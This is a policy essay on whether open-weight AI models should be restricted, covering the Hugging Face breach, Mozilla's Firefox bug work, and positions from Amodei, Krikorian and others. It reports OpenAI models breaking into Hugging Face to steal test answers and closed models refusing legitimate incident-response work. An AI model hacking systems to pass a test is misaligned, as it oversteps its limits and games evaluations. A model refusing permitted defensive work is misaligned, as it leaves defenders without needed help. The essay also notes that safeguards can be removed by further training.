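NVIDIA relies heavily on the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's staff first sent the log of more than 17,000 events to leading closed models for analysis, but the models' guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which according to Hugging Face "refused a large part of that work".

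Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days and didn't send the attack data or the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

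When it published this account, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol. For a test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. If Hugging Face had had this access during the attack, it might not have needed GLM-5.2.

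This is strong evidence that open weights can help a defender at short notice. It has little to do with scrutiny, because nobody had to inspect the weights or know how the developer had trained them. GLM-5.2 was useful because Hugging Face could run it privately and no outside company could block the work, and an attacker would value the same qualities.

Mozilla's greatest success with AI in security came from closed models. In early 2026, its engineers worked with Anthropic to scan Firefox using Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security bugs. They then tried an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model found (Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*). Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations (The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*).

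Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. An attacker would usually have to combine several such bugs to take over the browser, because Firefox isolates each website from the rest of the system. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, that total includes 41 bugs reported by outsiders and 111 found by Mozilla's staff. The staff found about a third of those 111 through Mythos Preview as well, and another third through other models.

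The model was only part of the reason for the better results. Earlier trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had produced too many false alarms to be practical. The results improved when Mozilla built a harness that let a model write and run a test for each suspected bug, which filtered out the guesses. Engineers can easily swap models in this system. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla also published a sample of the bug reports earlier than it normally would, so that other projects could learn from them.

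Firefox's open code fits the Joint Statement's argument well, since outsiders can study it and Anthropic's researchers had reported bugs they had found to Mozilla. Mozilla's use of a closed model fits less well, because Mozilla got a large safety benefit from a model whose weights it could not inspect, through the kind of selective access that supporters of closed models recommend. An open-weight model might have found many of the same bugs, but Mozilla's accounts include no such comparison on the same code. Selective access worked for a well-known organisation with months to prepare. Hugging Face is also well known, but it needed help within days, and the closed models it tried first refused much of the work.

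## The dispute over restricting open-weight models

Mozilla accepts that a developer cannot take back weights once others have downloaded them. It disagrees with critics of open release about how governments should respond, though by late 2026 the two sides were closer than their public arguments suggest.

### The case for restriction

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the critics' case to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He said that the scaling of open-source models was going down "a very dangerous path", and that a model released without controls is "entirely out of your hands". He was more worried about the models that scaling would produce than about those of 2023. Senator Blumenthal's office recorded the remarks in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*.

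Two later papers, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026), give the argument in detail. Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate the difficulty of recalling a released model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

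Basdevant and colleagues conceded in their framework that safeguards are another difficulty. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can at best make this laborious. Modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are in circulation. Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

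Nobody can monitor private copies of an open-weight model. The operator of a closed service can check who its customers are, look for misuse and close accounts, while a developer of open weights can rely on little more than a licence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models anyway. Users also sometimes use prompts to bypass a closed model's safeguards, but the developer can then fix the model for everyone at once.

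### Krikorian's reply

Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), answered Amodei's testimony three years later in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* He argues that a lab's power to cut off access comes from its contract with its customers and has no effect on anyone else, including the people Amodei fears, who he writes "were never customers".

He is right about the contract but probably wrong about the customers, since closed developers monitor their services because some customers misuse them. A criminal who wants an ability that no open model has must become a customer or steal the weights. The power to cut off a customer's access therefore matters most for the newest abilities, which are the ones Amodei was worried about.

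Krikorian also argues that capable open models are already beyond Washington's reach. He names the developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, and says that Hugging Face hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop. Open models vary widely in size, and even among the ten most downloaded open text models of mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is far too big for a laptop, and the models that do fit on one are not the critics' main concern.

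The existence of today's models is a good reason not to restrict new ones that are no more capable, but it doesn't justify releasing stronger ones. If no open model can yet help an amateur carry out a particular attack, the first one that can will add a danger, however many weaker models people already have. Krikorian's point about geography is harder to answer. An American rule can't stop Moonshot from publishing in Beijing, and if Moonshot is about to release an equally capable model, stopping an American company from doing so achieves little.

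His last argument is that the harness, the software around a model, matters more than the weights. One developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurse-advice line on the same model by using different harnesses. Mozilla reports that changing the harness can affect performance more than changing the model. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that open weights let anyone build a harness for a specialised task, whereas the provider of a closed model will build only a few.

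This is a good argument about ordinary products, but it does little to answer Amodei. A scammer can write his own harness, so rules for harnesses bind only the people who follow them. Krikorian makes the same objection to cutting off access. If harnesses matter so much, better software could also make a model that seemed safe at release more dangerous, and the developer couldn't withdraw it.

### Marginal risk

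Both sides appeal to marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do with existing tools. If a model gives instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, its marginal risk is low even though the instructions are harmful.

In March 2024, when the US Commerce Department was collecting opinions on open models, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, organised a letter from nearly 50 signatories to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to Mozilla (2024), the signatories asked the department to consider the marginal risks of open models compared with closed ones, and cited research from Stanford and Princeton that stressed how little evidence there was of new risks. They also asked for policy to focus more on applications than on models.

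The department's telecommunications agency largely agreed that July. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

Critics agree that the question matters but are less willing to wait for an answer. Özcan and colleagues argue that a lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake because nobody can reverse a release. Casper and colleagues want testers to measure what a model can do after someone has tampered with it, because testing only the published version would understate the risk.

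The marginal risk of an open model depends heavily on what it is compared with. It adds the risk of use without safeguards or supervision when compared with a closed model of equal ability, but it may add almost nothing when compared with last month's best open model. Each release raises that second baseline. Ten developers could each truthfully say that their model was only slightly more capable than the one before, and together they could publish something that none of them would have released in a single step. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible test for one release, but a poor one for a series unless somebody also sets a fixed limit.

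### What a four-month delay is worth

In its report on the state of open source AI, first published in July 2026 and revised in September, Mozilla used METR's data on "time horizons" to estimate how far open models trail closed ones. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

Mozilla puts the delay at about 4.4 months and finds that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks longer than the best open model can by a factor of:

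2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. An open model that trailed it by this factor would have a time horizon of about seven hours.

The research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure with an index that combines many tests. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI compares the gap in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

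It is less clear whether the gap is closing. According to Mozilla, the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, and if the rates for open and closed models both held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch's estimate of the delay rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Averages can also hide large differences between tasks; an earlier Epoch estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, ranged from 5 to 22 months.

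Four months is useful to defenders if they get the closed model first and can act quickly. Software companies often can. Mozilla fixed hundreds of Firefox bugs in about that time with early access to a closed model. Defense is much harder in biology. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

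The delay is an argument both for and against restrictions. If Washington stopped only American developers from publishing a dangerous model, a foreign one of similar ability would probably arrive a few months later, so the rule would achieve little beyond that delay. But an American company that published the weights of the best closed model would deprive defenders of those months. An open release that only matches the best existing open model makes almost no difference to defenders.

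This reasoning assumes that foreign developers will keep publishing, but Özcan and colleagues note questions about whether the Chinese government will continue to allow it. The delay also depends partly on foreign developers' access to American chips and models. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation, training one model on another's outputs, because he thinks distillation brings Chinese models to within months of the American frontier.

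### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's answer

In July 2026 the Trump administration was debating measures against Chinese open-weight models. The measures included sanctions and trade bans, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* lists other proposals, such as a national emergency declaration to restrict business involving the models and a ban on using them in government systems.

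Mozilla was among the first 25 organisations to sign Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that opposes restrictions on open-weight models. By 3 August, more than 270 had signed, including Google and OpenAI, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026).

The signatories accept most of the critics' factual claims. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, for the same reasons given in the Joint Statement and by the Open Secure AI Alliance: closed models also fail, and defenders need capable models. They ask governments for more computing power for researchers and start-ups and for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and urge them to avoid "premature restrictions".

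Amodei replied within days that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. Krikorian makes much the same point about cutting off access.

He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering cyberattacks, biology and alignment, with exemptions for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He admits that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He also rejects the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Krikorian published his article a few days after this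 answer, but in it he disputes the 2023 testimony and does not address the proposed tests.

### Accusations of commercial motive

Mozilla had questioned the closed companies' motives before. In its 2024 announcement, it wrote that their warnings about misuse hid "a clear agenda to stifle competition". Krikorian is more careful, saying that the loudest safety arguments arrived around the time models became cheap, which he calls a matter of incentives and "not evidence of a conspiracy". The timing doesn't fit Amodei well, because by Krikorian's own account Amodei gave his warning three years earlier.

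David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, went further in a post quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), writing that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Google and OpenAI weakened that charge by signing the letter. Amodei says he has never aimed to protect American companies from competition. Still, he has something to gain from a crackdown on distillation, since the administration has accused Moonshot of using it to copy from Anthropic, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports.

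Supporters of open models can just as easily be accused of self-interest. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the large companies behind the letter have business interests in open models. Microsoft and Google sell access to them, and many signatories would like to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mozilla also plans to earn money from open source AI. It found that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only 4% of the revenue, and Krikorian calls that gap "the prize".

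### Binding rules, tests and tiered release

Mozilla has never asked for open models to be exempt from regulation. In *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to US senators, Surman (2023) stated that open source developers should face oversight and binding rules. He wanted every project, open or not, to meet "minimum criteria of responsible release", and distinguished this from banning open source because of hypothetical harms. He argued that liability should be proportionate, so that a small non-profit doesn't face the same demands as a large company that releases models as part of its business. He also warned that some companies were using openness as "a facade".

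Surman was sceptical of claims that governments should regulate only applications, because developers build some risks into the model itself and are usually best placed to reduce them. This view is in tension with both the emphasis on applications in the letter Mozilla organised four months later and Krikorian's emphasis on the harness.

Surman did not define his minimum criteria. The 2024 letter called for better standards for testing and releasing open models, but Mozilla does not appear to have said whether it would accept a mandatory test that could stop a release. It also does not seem to have endorsed tiered release, in which how openly a model is released depends on the risk found in testing.

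Özcan and colleagues describe how tiers could work. Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology would agree on thresholds and test each advanced model against specific threats. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, its developer could let approved researchers download it, much as medical databases do, or let them work with it in a closed environment without holding the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

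Casper and colleagues favour a related practice, staged release, which lets a developer watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 with its open-weight model, gpt-oss. It promised to test the model under its own safety framework, delayed the release over safety concerns, and published the model that August. A developer can therefore test a model for safety and still release it openly, although in this case OpenAI assessed its own model.

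Voluntary tiers have an obvious weakness. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 with minimal constraints, even though it scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined set of general tests. Those tests don't measure the ability to build weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody could tell without a common test.

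Mandatory tests would fix that, but they could restrict open models more than closed ones, even under identical rules. A closed model with a dangerous ability might pass because its developer can block and monitor requests, while an open model with the same ability might fail because users can remove any protection. Amodei's policy could then amount to a ban on the most capable open models, though he hopes new training methods will make open weights safer and wants to settle the matter with tests. Mozilla could reasonably object if the thresholds were vague or if closed companies wrote them, but it would be harder to object to the principle, given what Surman asked for in 2023.

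### American policy in December 2026

The United States has no general ban on open-weight models. In June President Trump signed an executive order requiring a framework for testing advanced models before release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that in August officials told AI companies that the framework was voluntary and exempted open-weight models for the time being, though they were considering whether to include them. Tech Brew suggests that open models were exempted because a safety review is of little use if users can remove the safeguards afterwards, and because the exemption may encourage American companies to build more of them. It is unclear whether the exemption still stands.

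Policy on Chinese models is also unsettled. Mozilla's September report says that Washington "debated a ban and declined it", but The Decoder reports only that the administration backed off for now and preferred banning particular models to a general ban. Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

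*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three broader bills that would each create a regulator for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law.

| Bill | Main requirement | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans and independent checks, but no binding federal safety standards | In the July version, coverage depends on computing power, revenue and spending, so a large open-weight developer could fall under it |
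| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Weights would need approval before publication, unless the law exempts them |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests and safety standards | The government could stop publication, unless the law exempts open weights |

The thresholds for the FRONTIER Act come from Representative Trahan's office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), and Trahan has since revised the bill. The MONITOR Act resembles the licensing that Surman opposed in 2023, when he argued that a restrictive system would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

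A narrower proposal from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down dangerous models, and would require those companies to build the means to do so (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). Developers can't shut down copies of a model on other people's machines, so if Congress applied this requirement to open-weight models, it would in practice ban their release.
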